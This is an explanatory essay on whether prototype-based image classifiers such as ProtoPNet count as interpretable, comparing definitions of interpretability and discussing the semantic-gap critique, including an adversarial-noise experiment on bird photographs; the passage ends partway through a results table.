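# When a prototype network may be called interpretable, partially interpretable or not interpretable

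## How prototype networks classify images

A prototype network classifies an image by comparing it, or parts of it, with stored examples called prototypes. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet (prototypical part network), the starting point for most later work on photographs, and calls it interpretable because a user can see which stored examples a decision rests on. *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* (Saralajew, Rana and colleagues, 2024) calls that label misleading because the comparison happens inside a neural network whose workings nobody can follow. It would accept "partially interpretable" at most.

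### Classifiers and latent space

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Given a photograph of a bird, it might compute a score for each of 200 species and output the species with the highest score. A training algorithm runs the classifier on photographs that people have labelled and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine the scores, until the correct species usually scores highest. ResNet50, a standard image network, has about 26 million parameters.

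A computer represents a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels as a list of 150,528 numbers. Comparing two photographs of birds number by number works poorly, because a bird that turns its head or perches against a different sky can change many of the numbers. Image classifiers therefore usually begin with a neural network, a series of layers that each perform simple arithmetic on the output of the layer before. In a prototype network, this part is called the backbone. It turns the photograph into a much smaller set of vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers.

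Each vector is a point in the latent space, which has as many dimensions as the vector has entries. "Latent" means hidden, which fits because no one decided what the 57th entry, for example, should stand for. Training produced whatever values helped to separate the species. The distance between two points in latent space is easy to compute, but it is much harder to find out what two image regions must have in common for their points to lie close together.

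### Explaining afterwards, or by design

Many attempts to explain neural networks are post hoc, which the textbook chapter *Methods Overview* defines as applying a separate method to a model after training. A familiar example is a heat map that marks the regions of a photograph with the most influence on the output. Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that post hoc explanation could do serious harm in fields such as healthcare and criminal justice, and that designers should instead build models people can understand in the first place. The usual reason for preferring such models, given by Saralajew and colleagues, is that a post hoc method only approximates the outputs of a black box, so its explanation may not match what the model computes.

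A model is interpretable by design when its own computation is meant to serve as its explanation. In the ProtoPNet paper, Chen, Rudin and colleagues write that post hoc visualisations do not explain how a network actually reaches its decisions, whereas ProtoPNet classifies images using the same similarities it displays. *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, by Moffett, Willard, Rudin and colleagues, still presents these networks as an interpretable alternative to black boxes and calls their self-explanations faithful.

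### One photograph of a woodpecker

ProtoPNet's bird images come from CUB-200-2011, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, gathered them from the photo site Flickr and paid online workers to filter out bad ones. Workers also drew a box around each bird, marked the positions of 15 body parts and recorded 312 yes-or-no attributes, most of them about the colour, pattern or shape of a part. Some pairs of species, including many sparrows, look nearly the same even to expert birdwatchers, and the 2011 baseline classified only 10.3% of uncropped photographs correctly. ProtoPNet trains on the species labels and not the part positions, although Chen and colleagues use the boxes to crop the pictures in their main experiments.

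One test photograph shows a red-bellied woodpecker. The network first passes it through the backbone, which consists of the convolutional layers of a standard network such as VGG-16 or ResNet-34, plus two small added layers. The backbone outputs a 7 by 7 grid. Each position holds a vector, called a latent patch, of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version. The grid keeps the layout of the photograph, so the latent patch in the top left corner corresponds, at least roughly, to the top left of the photograph.

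Next comes the comparison. ProtoPNet stores ten prototypes for every species, 2,000 in all, and each prototype is a vector of the same length as a latent patch. The network measures the distance from each of the 49 latent patches to each prototype, which makes 98,000 distances for a single photograph, and converts every distance into a similarity score. For each prototype it keeps only the highest of the 49 scores. Chen and colleagues give a latent patch at distance $d$ from a prototype the score

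$$s(d) = \log \frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \epsilon}$$

Here $d$ is the straight-line distance in latent space, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant that prevents division by zero when patch and prototype coincide. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$ and natural logarithms, a latent patch at a squared distance of 0.0014 from the prototype scores log(1.0014 / 0.0015), or about 6.50. At a squared distance of 0.094, the score falls to log(1.094 / 0.0941), or about 2.45. An exact match would score 9.21. As the distance grows, the score approaches zero but stays positive.

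Papers give the formula in two versions. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) omits the squares, which would give the first patch a score of 3.32 instead of 6.50. *Beyond $L_2$* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) keeps the squares. For any one prototype, the same latent patch scores highest in both versions, because both scores fall as distance grows. But the size of the scores differs, and the last step uses that size.

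That last step is the classification head. It multiplies each similarity score by a weight and adds up the results for each species. For the woodpecker photograph, Chen and colleagues print the three leading entries for the correct species and for a similar one, the red-cockaded woodpecker:

| Species of the prototype | Similarity score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-bellied (head) | 6.499 | 1.180 | 7.669 |
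| Red-bellied (wing) | 4.392 | 1.127 | 4.950 |
| Red-bellied (third prototype) | 3.890 | 1.108 | 4.310 |
| Red-cockaded (first) | 2.452 | 1.046 | 2.565 |
| Red-cockaded (second) | 2.125 | 1.091 | 2.318 |
| Red-cockaded (third) | 1.945 | 1.069 | 2.079 |

Adding the remaining prototypes brings the red-bellied woodpecker's total to 32.736 points and the red-cockaded woodpecker's to 16.886. The network calculates the same sum for all 200 species and outputs the one with the highest total.

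Anyone can check that 6.499 times 1.180 makes 7.669, and the network uses these numbers directly in its decision, with no second model in between. This is the strength of the claim that the network is interpretable by design. But checking the multiplication doesn't explain the 6.499, which depends on where the backbone placed two vectors.

### Training and projection

Training has three stages, and Chen and colleagues allow for several rounds of them. In the first, an algorithm adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together in many small corrections, each of which reduces a measure of error. The head stays fixed meanwhile, with a weight of 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between a prototype and every other species. The measure of error is a sum:

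$$\text{CrsEnt} + \lambda_1\,\text{Clst} + \lambda_2\,\text{Sep}$$

The cross-entropy term, CrsEnt, penalises wrong answers. Clst is the squared distance between a training photograph's latent patches and the prototypes of its own species, measured for the closest patch and prototype and averaged over all training photographs. Minimising it pulls at least one patch of every photograph towards a prototype of the right species. Sep is the same quantity for prototypes of the wrong species, with a minus sign in front, so minimising it pushes patches away from those prototypes. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much each term counts.

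Training therefore shapes the latent space so that distances to prototypes separate the species. Chen and colleagues expect the resulting clusters to be semantically meaningful, and their printed examples fit that expectation (albatross heads lie near an albatross head, and yellow wing stripes near a yellow wing stripe). But species labels are the only human judgement in the three loss terms, and none of the terms rewards the network for placing image parts close together when a person would find them similar.

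At the end of this stage a prototype is a free-floating vector. It may sit at a point in latent space where no region of any photograph lands, and then there is no picture of it to show. The second stage, projection, removes the difficulty by replacing each prototype with the nearest latent patch from a training photograph of the same species:

$$p_{\text{new}} = \underset{q \in Q}{\arg\min}\; d(q, p_{\text{old}})$$

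Here $Q$ contains all latent patches of all training photographs of that species, $d$ is again the straight-line distance, and "arg min" picks the patch $q$ with the smallest distance. Each prototype now has a source photograph and a position in it. To display a prototype, Chen and colleagues enlarge the 7 by 7 map of its similarity scores on the source photograph to the photograph's full size, then cut out the smallest rectangle of the photograph that encloses the top 5% of values. Hoffmann and colleagues call projection crucial to the claim of interpretability. An earlier prototype network by Li and colleagues instead used a decoder, an extra network that draws a picture from a latent vector, but according to Chen and colleagues the decoder failed to produce realistic pictures when trained on natural images.

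Moving the prototypes could make correct predictions wrong. Chen and colleagues prove a limit on this effect. If the prototypes move only a little, and the head's weights are 1 for a prototype's own species and 0 for the rest, then projection lowers the correct species' score by at most $m' \log((1+\delta)(2-\delta))$ and raises any other score by at most the same amount. Here $m'$ is the number of prototypes per species, and $\delta$, between 0 and 1, reflects how far the prototypes may move. With ten prototypes per species, the limit is 7 to 8 points. A correct prediction is therefore guaranteed to survive projection only if the correct species leads by some 14 to 16 points, which is about the size of the red-bellied woodpecker's lead over the red-cockaded.

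In the third stage, the algorithm tunes the head while the backbone and prototypes stay frozen. A penalty pushes the weights between prototypes and other species from −0.5 towards zero, because Chen and colleagues want the model to rely less on reasoning of the form "this is species A because it lacks the marks of species B". *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers on such networks, describes the final weights as constrained to be positive. The original procedure only penalises weights to other species, so they can still be negative.

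The finished networks classify between 76.1% and 80.2% of cropped test photographs correctly, depending on the backbone. The same backbones without prototypes reach 74.6% to 82.3%. Prototypes lower accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points, and they raise it slightly with the two VGG backbones. All these figures may be somewhat too high. Caltech, which hosts the bird photographs, warns that some also appear in ImageNet, the large general collection on which ProtoPNet's backbones are first trained.

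### Shallow prototype networks

*A Review of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers* (Nova and Estévez, 2015) traces an older prototype method, learning vector quantization (LVQ), to Teuvo Kohonen's work in the late 1980s. LVQ gives each class one or more prototypes and assigns a new input the class of its nearest prototype. Training goes through labelled examples one at a time. In the popular variant LVQ2.1, when an example falls near the border between two classes, training moves the nearest prototype of the right class a small step towards the example and the nearest prototype of the wrong class a small step away.

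Basic LVQ has no backbone. Its prototypes lie in the input space, so a prototype for images of handwritten digits is itself a grid of pixels that people can view. The distance to a new image is a sum over pixels, so a user can also see which pixels added to it. Such models are shallow prototype networks, while ProtoPNet, which makes its comparisons in a latent space, is a deep one. Saralajew and colleagues accept shallow networks as interpretable for three reasons: the prototypes belong to the input space or map easily onto it, people can understand the distance equation, and they can understand the rule that the nearest prototype determines the class.

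However, a prototype that lies in the input space is not necessarily meaningful. *Prototype selection for interpretable classification* (2012) points out that LVQ may put its prototypes anywhere. If every data point is an English word, a user learns very little from a prototype that blends hundreds of words. ProtoPNet is better than plain LVQ in this one respect, because after projection each of its prototypes comes from a real photograph.

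Shallow networks became less popular because they perform worse on complex data. Saralajew and colleagues calculate that an LVQ model with one prototype per ImageNet class would need 150 million parameters, nearly six times as many as ResNet50. In their tests on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a modern form of LVQ with two prototypes per digit classified 80.5% correctly. LVQ also compares whole inputs, so it cannot single out a part of an image, such as a woodpecker's head. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes this as a drawback of older prototype methods in general, and describes comparison by parts as more flexible and more interpretable.

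### Backbone, comparison, head

Saralajew and colleagues find that most deep prototype networks have the same three parts: a backbone that maps the input into latent space, a comparison of the result with the prototypes, and a head that turns the similarity scores into a class. Later designs tend to change only one or two of these. TesNet compares vectors by angle instead of distance, and Moffett and colleagues report that this change raises accuracy in five architectures. PIP-Net omits projection. ProtoTree replaces the weighted sum with a decision tree, and LucidPPN adds a second backbone to process colour and shape separately.

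Elhadri and colleagues summarise the case for calling ProtoPNet interpretable as follows: the head is a simple linear model, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes show meaningful pieces of the training data. These reasons mostly concern the second and third parts of the network. They leave the backbone unexplained, though it determines what will count as near before any comparison is made. The comparison uses a distance as simple as LVQ's, but between vectors whose entries don't correspond to named features. The head adds up weighted scores, whereas LVQ assigns the class of the nearest prototype, so in ProtoPNet a less similar prototype with a large weight can affect the result more than a closer one.

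## What "interpretable" has been taken to mean

Researchers who study prototype networks share no definition of "interpretable". Hoffmann and colleagues know of none that everyone accepts, so they choose one for their own experiments. Many papers call a model interpretable without defining the word. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) considered whether everyone agrees on an unwritten definition or the term is ill-defined, which would give claims about interpretability a "quasi-scientific character". After reviewing the literature, he concluded that the term is ill-defined and asked anyone who calls a model interpretable to choose a specific definition first.

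Chen et al. and Saralajew et al. define "interpretable" differently, so some of their disagreement about ProtoPNet is about what the word means.

### Definitions used to judge prototype networks

Chen and colleagues set out to define a form of interpretability that "agrees with the way humans describe their own thinking in classification tasks". A birdwatcher might justify calling a bird a clay-coloured sparrow by saying that its head and wing bars look like those of a typical one. Radiologists compare a suspected tumour with prototypical images of tumours. A network is interpretable in this sense if it too compares parts of an image with prototypical parts and its prediction depends on that comparison. More briefly, Chen and colleagues say that their model has "a transparent reasoning process when making predictions".

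Chen and colleagues don't try to measure how interpretable the network is. Other researchers had scored the units inside image networks by how much the regions that activate a unit overlap with concepts people had labelled. But the existing collection of labelled concepts was meant for networks that classify scenes and objects, and Chen and colleagues point out that it may lack the concepts a bird classifier detects. They rely instead on a qualitative resemblance between the network's reasoning and a person's.

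The word "describe" matters in their definition because, as Lipton observes, people may explain their decisions by a different process from the one they used to make them. A birdwatcher may recognise a sparrow instantly and think of its wing bars only when asked. Chen and colleagues model their network on how people justify a classification, which leaves open whether its similarity scores match what people see as similar.

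Saralajew and colleagues adopt a definition from a 2022 textbook by Christoph Molnar, under which a model is interpretable if "its behavior and predictions are understandable to humans". This definition doesn't require a particular form of reasoning, so a short formula could qualify as easily as a comparison with examples. It is also more demanding than Chen and colleagues' definition, because it covers the model's general behaviour as well as single predictions. Saralajew and colleagues value this understanding because a user or developer who interprets the model correctly learns how it works, how to fix or improve it, and whether to trust it.

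Hoffmann and colleagues take their definition from *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018). By that definition, an interpretable system must produce descriptions "simple enough for a person to understand", in "a vocabulary that is meaningful to the user". Hoffmann and colleagues add that the description must be credible, meaning that it matches the model's internal reasoning, since a simple description that doesn't match it has no value. They believe that Chen and colleagues had the same thing in mind, and infer that ProtoPNet is interpretable only if the image patches it treats as similar are the ones people see as similar.

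### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

Lipton separates post hoc explanation from transparency, which means some understanding of how the model itself works. He describes transparency at the level of the whole model, its parts, and the algorithm that trained it.

A model is simulatable if a person can contemplate all of it at once. The person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but he thinks human cognition is so limited that the possible limits differ by only several orders of magnitude. Gilpin and colleagues estimate that a ResNet, the type of network that often serves as ProtoPNet's backbone, performs about 10 billion operations to classify one image. At one operation per second, a person would need more than 300 years to do the same.

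Decomposability allows larger models but requires an intuitive explanation for each input, parameter and calculation. For example, a branch in a medical decision tree might stand for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Because each input must make sense on its own, the requirement excludes some models built on heavily engineered or anonymous features. Lipton also warns against taking these explanations at face value. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination might be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

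A deep prototype network is only partly decomposable. A weight in the classification head has a plain meaning, which is how many points one unit of similarity to a given prototype adds to a species' total, but an entry in a latent vector does not. "Partially interpretable" can therefore be taken to mean that some parts of the model have an intuitive explanation, with whoever uses the label stating which parts.

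Algorithmic transparency concerns training. For a linear model, one can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on unseen data. Lipton notes that no such guarantee exists for modern deep learning. ProtoPNet again meets the criterion only in part. Chen and colleagues tune the head by solving a convex problem, in which any solution that small changes cannot improve is the best overall, but they train the backbone and the prototypes by ordinary deep learning, without that guarantee.

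Lipton remarks that humans have none of these forms of transparency, which may be a reason not to demand all of them from a machine. But it also makes a network that reasons "like a human" less reassuring.

### Definitions that depend on the field and the user

Rudin, a co-author of the ProtoPNet paper, says interpretability cannot have an all-purpose definition. In her view, an interpretable model is usually one whose form the designers have constrained so that it is useful to someone or fits what people know about the field. A designer might, for example, require that predicted risk never falls as a certain input rises, or that the inputs' effects add up. For tables of data, Rudin often uses sparsity, which means limiting a model to a few terms, because people can handle only seven things at once, give or take two.

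Sparsity can enter the training problem directly. For a family $\mathcal{F}$ of logical models, such as decision trees, Rudin writes the problem as

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \left( \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1[f \text{ misclassifies example } i] + \lambda \cdot \text{size}(f) \right)$$

The first term is the fraction of the $n$ training examples that the model misclassifies, and the size is the number of rules or leaves. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the best model includes an extra rule only if the rule lowers the error by at least one percentage point. One algorithm of this kind produced three rules that use age, sex and previous offences to predict whether someone will be arrested within two years. On data from a Florida county, the rules perform about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses more than 130 factors.

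This approach does not work for photographs, because a rule that mentions only five pixels would be short but useless. Rudin acknowledges that computer vision has no clear definition of interpretability and suggests finding one by looking at how experts explain difficult images to each other. Experts point to parts of the image and say why those parts matter, and Chen and colleagues based their definition on this practice.

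One may object that designers who define interpretability for their own field can choose a definition that their model already meets. Rudin would presumably answer that the definition comes from experts' habits, not from the model. This reply is fair but incomplete. The definition does exclude some explanations, such as heat maps, which show which region a network uses but not how it uses it. However, a definition based on the form of an explanation is easier to meet than one that also tests whether anybody understands it.

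In *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something to a human in understandable terms. They rank three ways of evaluating it. The most demanding tests the explanation with its intended users on their real task. A less demanding one gives lay people a simplified task, and the least demanding replaces people with a measurable proxy, such as the depth of a decision tree. By this standard, a model's size is only a proxy for interpretability, and someone still has to show that smaller models help.

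Gilpin and colleagues pass on a warning that human judges favour simple descriptions, so researchers who rely on tests with people may end up building persuasive systems instead of transparent ones. Murdoch and colleagues (2019), in *Definitions, Methods, and Applications in Interpretable Machine Learning*, guard against this by asking separately that an interpretation be relevant to a particular audience and that it accurately capture what the model has learned.

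### Explanation, interpretation and doubts about both

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that neural networks are already explainable, however large they are, because a longer explanation is harder to read but is still an explanation. Their example is a network with 18 layers that sorts mammograms by breast tissue density. To explain one of its classifications, they would list every weight and connection, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that picks the most probable class. The classification then follows by arithmetic.

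A complex explanation is hard to understand, but how hard depends on the person. One that satisfies the network's engineer may mean nothing to a radiologist. Erasmus and colleagues therefore define interpretation as something one does to an explanation to make it more understandable, and interpretability as the ability to provide such an interpretation. ProtoPNet's display of prototypes fits this account well, because it explains the same classification as the full list of weights with far fewer and more familiar items. But a heat map for an ordinary black box could fit too, so the account gives little help in deciding whether ProtoPNet deserves a label that the black box does not.

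Erasmus and colleagues call one explanation local relative to another if it covers only some of the same cases. For example, if a network has learned to output the absolute value $|x|$ of its input, "it returns the input unchanged" is a correct local explanation for positive inputs but is wrong for $x = -1$. Their term "partial interpretation" is easily confused with Saralajew and colleagues' "partially interpretable". A partial interpretation leaves part of the original explanation unchanged, usually the thing being explained, whereas a partially interpretable model is one that people can understand some of but not the rest.

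"Explainable" is also used inconsistently. Gilpin and colleagues use it for something stronger than "interpretable", since an explainable model is interpretable by default but the reverse does not hold. Rudin uses "explainable" machine learning for the weaker option, in which a second model imitates a black box. For Erasmus and colleagues, every network is explainable from the start. Readers therefore learn very little from a claim that prototype networks are "explainable" unless the writer says whose usage it follows.

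Erasmus and colleagues report that Krishnan, in *Against Interpretability*, considers the search for a definition of interpretability misguided because it reduces every problem with opaque models to making them more transparent, when other remedies exist. For example, a hospital can check whether a classifier stays accurate with a new scanner by testing it on images from that scanner. Erasmus and colleagues find the point about other remedies compelling but see no reason to give up on defining the term, especially while people confuse it with related terms. Their reply seems right for prototype networks. The designers advertise these networks as interpretable, so a buyer needs to know what that means, even if some of the buyer's worries have other solutions.

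### Where the definitions part

The definitions differ over what a person is supposed to understand, who that person is, how fully they must understand it, and whether the explanation has to be faithful to the model.

| Definition | What a person understands | Who | How completely | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | How the model reaches a prediction | People who classify by comparing parts | Not specified | Required |
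| Saralajew and colleagues, after Molnar | Behaviour and predictions | Humans | Not specified | Not in the definition |
| Gilpin and colleagues | A description of the system | The user | By degrees | Separate, under "completeness" |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | A description of the system | The user | Not specified | Required |
| Lipton, simulatability | The whole model | A person with limited time | Fully | Automatic |
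| Lipton, decomposability | Each part | A person | Every part | Automatic |
| Rudin | The model, through its restricted form | People in the field | On a spectrum | Required |

A reader can follow how ProtoPNet's similarity scores for the red-bellied woodpecker add up to the total for that class, but can't work out from them what the head prototype will score on the next photograph. ProtoPNet can therefore satisfy a definition that covers only the final steps of a single prediction without satisfying Molnar's.

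Interpretability also depends on who has to understand the model. "Humans" could mean anyone, whereas Gilpin and colleagues tie success to the user's knowledge and even biases. An ornithologist may see from a picture of a wing bar exactly why two sparrows differ, while a beginner may not know what to look at. Rudin also considers access, counting a model as a black box if it is too complicated to comprehend or if its owner keeps it secret. She believes that COMPAS would be interpretable if the company published it.

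Most of the definitions leave room for argument about how complete an explanation must be. For Gilpin and colleagues, an explanation is more complete when it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. A perfectly complete explanation of a neural network always exists, in the form of a printout of all its parameters and operations, but nobody could understand it. They therefore recommend judging a method by how it performs along the whole range from the simplest explanations to the most complete. Rudin also describes a spectrum, running from models in which people understand how all the variables work together to models with a single light constraint. Even Chen and colleagues write of a "level of interpretability" that other interpretable networks lack. If interpretability comes in degrees, anyone who calls a model "interpretable" without qualification has made an unstated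 decision about how much is enough.

### Why faithfulness needs its own requirement

A false explanation can be very easy to understand. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested again, using age and criminal history but not race. Because age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, a second model could reproduce most of the predictions from race alone. The resulting explanation might be "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black". This sentence is simple and uses familiar words, but it misdescribes what the first model computes, even though the two models' predictions may match nearly all the time.

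So agreement between outputs is not enough for faithfulness. Completeness has the same weakness if one measures it only by how well an explanation lets people anticipate behaviour, because the race-based copy would do well on that measure. Faithfulness concerns the computation itself, so Hoffmann and colleagues' demand that a description match the "internal reasoning" adds a requirement that better prediction alone would not satisfy.

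Lipton describes a post hoc method from 1999 that trains an ordinary neural network, then finds the training examples nearest to a new input in the network's latent space. A user might see much the same display as with ProtoPNet, with the input image shown alongside the stored images it resembles. However, ProtoPNet uses these similarities to make its prediction, whereas the network in the older method makes its prediction without using the neighbours. A definition of interpretability that considers only whether users understand the display cannot distinguish between the two methods.

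A faithful explanation can also leave out a great deal. ProtoPNet's list of scores and weights accurately records its last step but omits how the backbone placed the image patches. Whether such an omission is harmless depends partly on what users are told. Gilpin and colleagues consider it fundamentally unethical to win trust with a simplified description if users cannot understand its limitations. By that standard, a faithful account of the last step misleads users who take it for an account of the whole decision.

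### Three conditions for shallow networks

Molnar's definition is too general to check directly. Saralajew and colleagues make it more concrete by giving three reasons for accepting shallow networks such as LVQ as interpretable: the prototypes are in the input space or easily mapped to it, the distance is comprehensible, and the decision rule is intelligible. They add that prototypes in the input space summarise what distinguishes the classes and give users a trustworthy example of each class. A comprehensible distance lets people understand how an input differs from a prototype.

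The condition on distance contains two demands that are easy to run together. For an input $x$ and a prototype $p$ with $m$ entries each, the squared straight-line distance is

$$d^2(x,p) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} (x_j - p_j)^2$$

In a shallow network for handwritten digits, each term in the equation corresponds to one pixel. A large term means the new digit has ink where the prototype has none, or the reverse. ProtoPNet uses the same equation on latent vectors, whose entries have no such plain meaning. Only the shallow network gives people the understanding that the condition is meant to ensure.

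It is less clear whether deep networks meet the condition on prototypes. Projection ties every ProtoPNet prototype to a patch of a real photograph. One could argue that the prototype therefore "maps easily" to the input space, but only if the displayed rectangle shows what the latent patch encodes, since the two are different objects.

Saralajew and colleagues compare the decision rule of LVQ with that of radial basis function networks, an older kind of model that also measures distances to stored points in the input space. They accept that these points need not belong to a class, but they object to the last step, where the network adds up similarities with unconstrained weights. A model with visible prototypes and a simple distance can therefore still fail to count as interpretable because of its decision rule.

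All three conditions depend on the user more than they might seem to. An engineer will understand the distance equation, but a doctor who has not used summation notation since school may not. A fairer claim is that a shallow network can be explained to most people with some patience. That may be all Saralajew and colleagues need.

### A linear model with 10,000 coefficients

People often cite linear models as the standard example of interpretability, and Lipton's paper is partly an attack on that habit. Take a model that scores documents by adding up 10,000 terms:

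$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{10{,}000} w_j x_j$$

Each $x_j$ records how often a certain word occurs, and each $w_j$ is a coefficient learned in training. If the score is positive, the model assigns the document to class A, and otherwise to class B.

The model is not simulatable, because nobody can keep 10,000 coefficients in mind and, at ten seconds per term, the calculation could take almost 28 hours. It is decomposable, because every input is a word count and every coefficient shows how strongly a word counts for or against class A. It would stop being decomposable if engineers replaced the words with elaborate combinations of them, as they often must to make linear models competitive. In one comparison Lipton cites from his own work, linear models approached the accuracy of recurrent neural networks only when they were no longer decomposable. Training is transparent with either kind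 of input.

The model meets one of Rudin's criteria but not another. The effects of its inputs add up, and she counts additive models as a known interpretable form, but it is far from sparse. By contrast, one of the scoring systems she recommends, for predicting arrest after release from prison, has five terms, each worth plus or minus one point, which a person can add up without a calculator.

One natural response is to show users only the largest terms. This fits Gilpin and colleagues' definition, because a short list is simple and uses familiar words. Suppose that, for one document, the ten largest terms are +0.5 each and the other 9,990 are −0.001 each. The short list adds up to +5, which indicates class A. The omitted terms add up to −9.99, so the actual score is −4.99 and the model chooses class B. Every term on the short list is accurate, but the list supports the wrong conclusion.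 It therefore fails Hoffmann and colleagues' test of credibility as a description of this decision, while the full list passes that test but is not simple enough.

Molnar's definition leaves this case undecided. A user knows whether each word raises or lowers the score, and so knows something about how the model behaves in all situations, but does not understand the model as a whole. Anyone applying the definition must first decide whether it requires understanding the whole model or only the direction of each word's effect.

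### A very deep decision tree

A decision tree classifies an input by a series of yes-or-no questions, each depending on the previous answer, until it reaches a leaf that gives the class. A full tree with 20 levels of questions contains 1,048,575 questions, but only 20 of them are used to classify any one input.

Lipton notices this mismatch and suggests that simulatability may have two versions, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for one prediction. The tree fails badly on size but does fairly well on work, since a patient could, in a few minutes, follow the 20 questions that led to a diagnosis. The linear model fails both versions because every prediction uses the coefficient of every nonzero input.

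The tree therefore qualifies as interpretable more easily under a definition that concerns predictions than under one that concerns models. Rudin partly supports calling it interpretable, writing that a logical model can be interpretable when it is large overall but each explanation is small. But her training objective penalises the tree's size, and she criticises older methods for growing trees with 200 conditions where five would be equally accurate. Those methods add conditions one at a time without looking for the best tree overall, so they also lack the guarantees that make a linear model's training transparent.

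Twenty questions are already more than the seven or so things Rudin expects people to handle at once. In a tree with 500 levels, the explanation of one prediction can be as unwieldy as the linear model's list. Each question may still have a plain meaning, so the tree stays decomposable. Lipton concludes that neither linear models nor decision trees are intrinsically interpretable, and that large enough ones may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

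Erasmus and colleagues discuss the trees that researchers sometimes train to imitate a neural network, hoping that people will find the tree easier to understand. When the network is useful, the tree tends to be huge, and shrinking it makes the imitation less accurate. They add that understanding one model does not automatically mean understanding an equivalent one, just as a person may understand a sentence in English but not its exact translation. So a network's equivalence to a tree is not evidence that anyone understands either of them.

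An LVQ model for ImageNet with 150 million parameters satisfies all three of Saralajew and colleagues' conditions. To classify one image by hand, a person would have to subtract 150 million pairs of numbers, which would take nearly five years at one per second. Saralajew and colleagues list the parameter count among the limitations of shallow networks but call these networks interpretable "despite" it, so they evidently don't require simulatability. Their standard is much closer to decomposability. Their complaint that deep prototype networks are at best "partially interpretable" must therefore rest on the lack of any meaning a person could attach to distances in latent space, not on the size of the backbone.

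## Whether the network's similarity is human similarity

Distances in latent space could still be useful to people if they matched the similarities people see. A birdwatcher who tells a friend that two sparrows have similar heads doesn't need to explain how her eyes and brain reached that judgement, because her friend can look for himself. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that ProtoPNet's users cannot rely on such a match, because two image patches may be close in latent space and have nothing in common that a person would recognise. They call this mismatch the semantic gap.

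### From "this looks like that" to an equivalence

Chen and colleagues expect users to take the resemblance between a prototype and a patch as a reason for the classification, as people do when they explain their decisions to each other. Hoffmann and colleagues add that such an explanation only works if both people find the two things similar for the same reasons. If a birdwatcher says a bird looks like a certain species because of the stripe over its eye, but her friend thinks she means the shape of its beak, he can agree about the resemblance without learning why she chose that species.

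If the network's scores depend on something other than what the user sees, the user has to work out what they do depend on. That means making sense of the latent vectors, which Hoffmann and colleagues do not consider interpretable because they are the outputs of a convolutional backbone. Showing the pictures is therefore not enough. They conclude that ProtoPNet can be interpretable only if the following holds for any two patches $a$ and $b$:

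$$\text{ProtoPNet scores } a \text{ and } b \text{ as similar} \iff a \text{ and } b \text{ look similar to a person}$$

Gilpin and colleagues demand a vocabulary that is meaningful to the user. ProtoPNet's vocabulary consists of resemblances between pictures, so applying their demand means asking whether pictures the network scores as similar also look similar to people.

The premise is about the reasons for a judgement, but the equivalence is only about verdicts. Two judges who go by the same reasons will reach the same verdicts, but two judges can also agree on every case for different reasons. If every red-headed bird in a collection has a short beak, one judge can go by colour and the other by beak, and nobody will notice until a red-headed bird with a long beak turns up. So the equivalence is necessary for shared reasons but doesn't guarantee them. This is enough for Hoffmann and colleagues,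 who only need to show that the equivalence fails. But a repaired network could pass every comparison with human judgement and still rely on something its users never think of.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also holds that a method's measure of similarity should match a human's. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) lists a "semantic similarity gap with humans" among the known weaknesses of prototype networks, although it proposes such a network itself.

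### Moving a match with noise

The first experiment tests whether patches with a high similarity score always look alike to people. Hoffmann and colleagues trained three ProtoPNets on the bird photographs, with ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG-19 as backbones. They took a correctly classified test photograph and chose a prototype that matched it in a sensible place, such as a head prototype whose best match was the bird's head. Then they computed a faint pattern of noise that would move the best match to the bird's stomach.

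Let $s_{\text{old}}$ be the average similarity score between the prototype and the latent patches at the original place, and $s_{\text{new}}$ the average score at the place where the match is supposed to go. For a photograph $x$, the noise $\delta$ solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; \big[\, s_{\text{new}}(x+\delta) - s_{\text{old}}(x+\delta)\,\big] \quad \text{subject to } |\delta_i| \le \tfrac{8}{255} \text{ for every } i$$

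Under the constraint, each colour value may change by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The method, projected gradient descent, calculates which small change to each value would raise the objective, adjusts the values in that direction and trims any change that exceeds the limit. It repeats this 40 times. Hoffmann and colleagues add noise only to the two parts of the photograph that matter.

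In the examples Hoffmann and colleagues print, the noise is invisible and the network still assigns the right species, but the prototype of a head now scores higher on the stomach than it did on the head. They consider scores of 4 or more very high for these networks, and they describe the scores of the misplaced matches as remarkably high.

They also measured how often the attack works, using 200 correctly classified test photographs for each of two backbones. They then repeated the measurement on networks trained adversarially, meaning on photographs containing noise designed to mislead the network.

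| Backbone and training | Accuracy without noise | Photographs with a movable match |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 75.8% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 56.3% | 34.0% |
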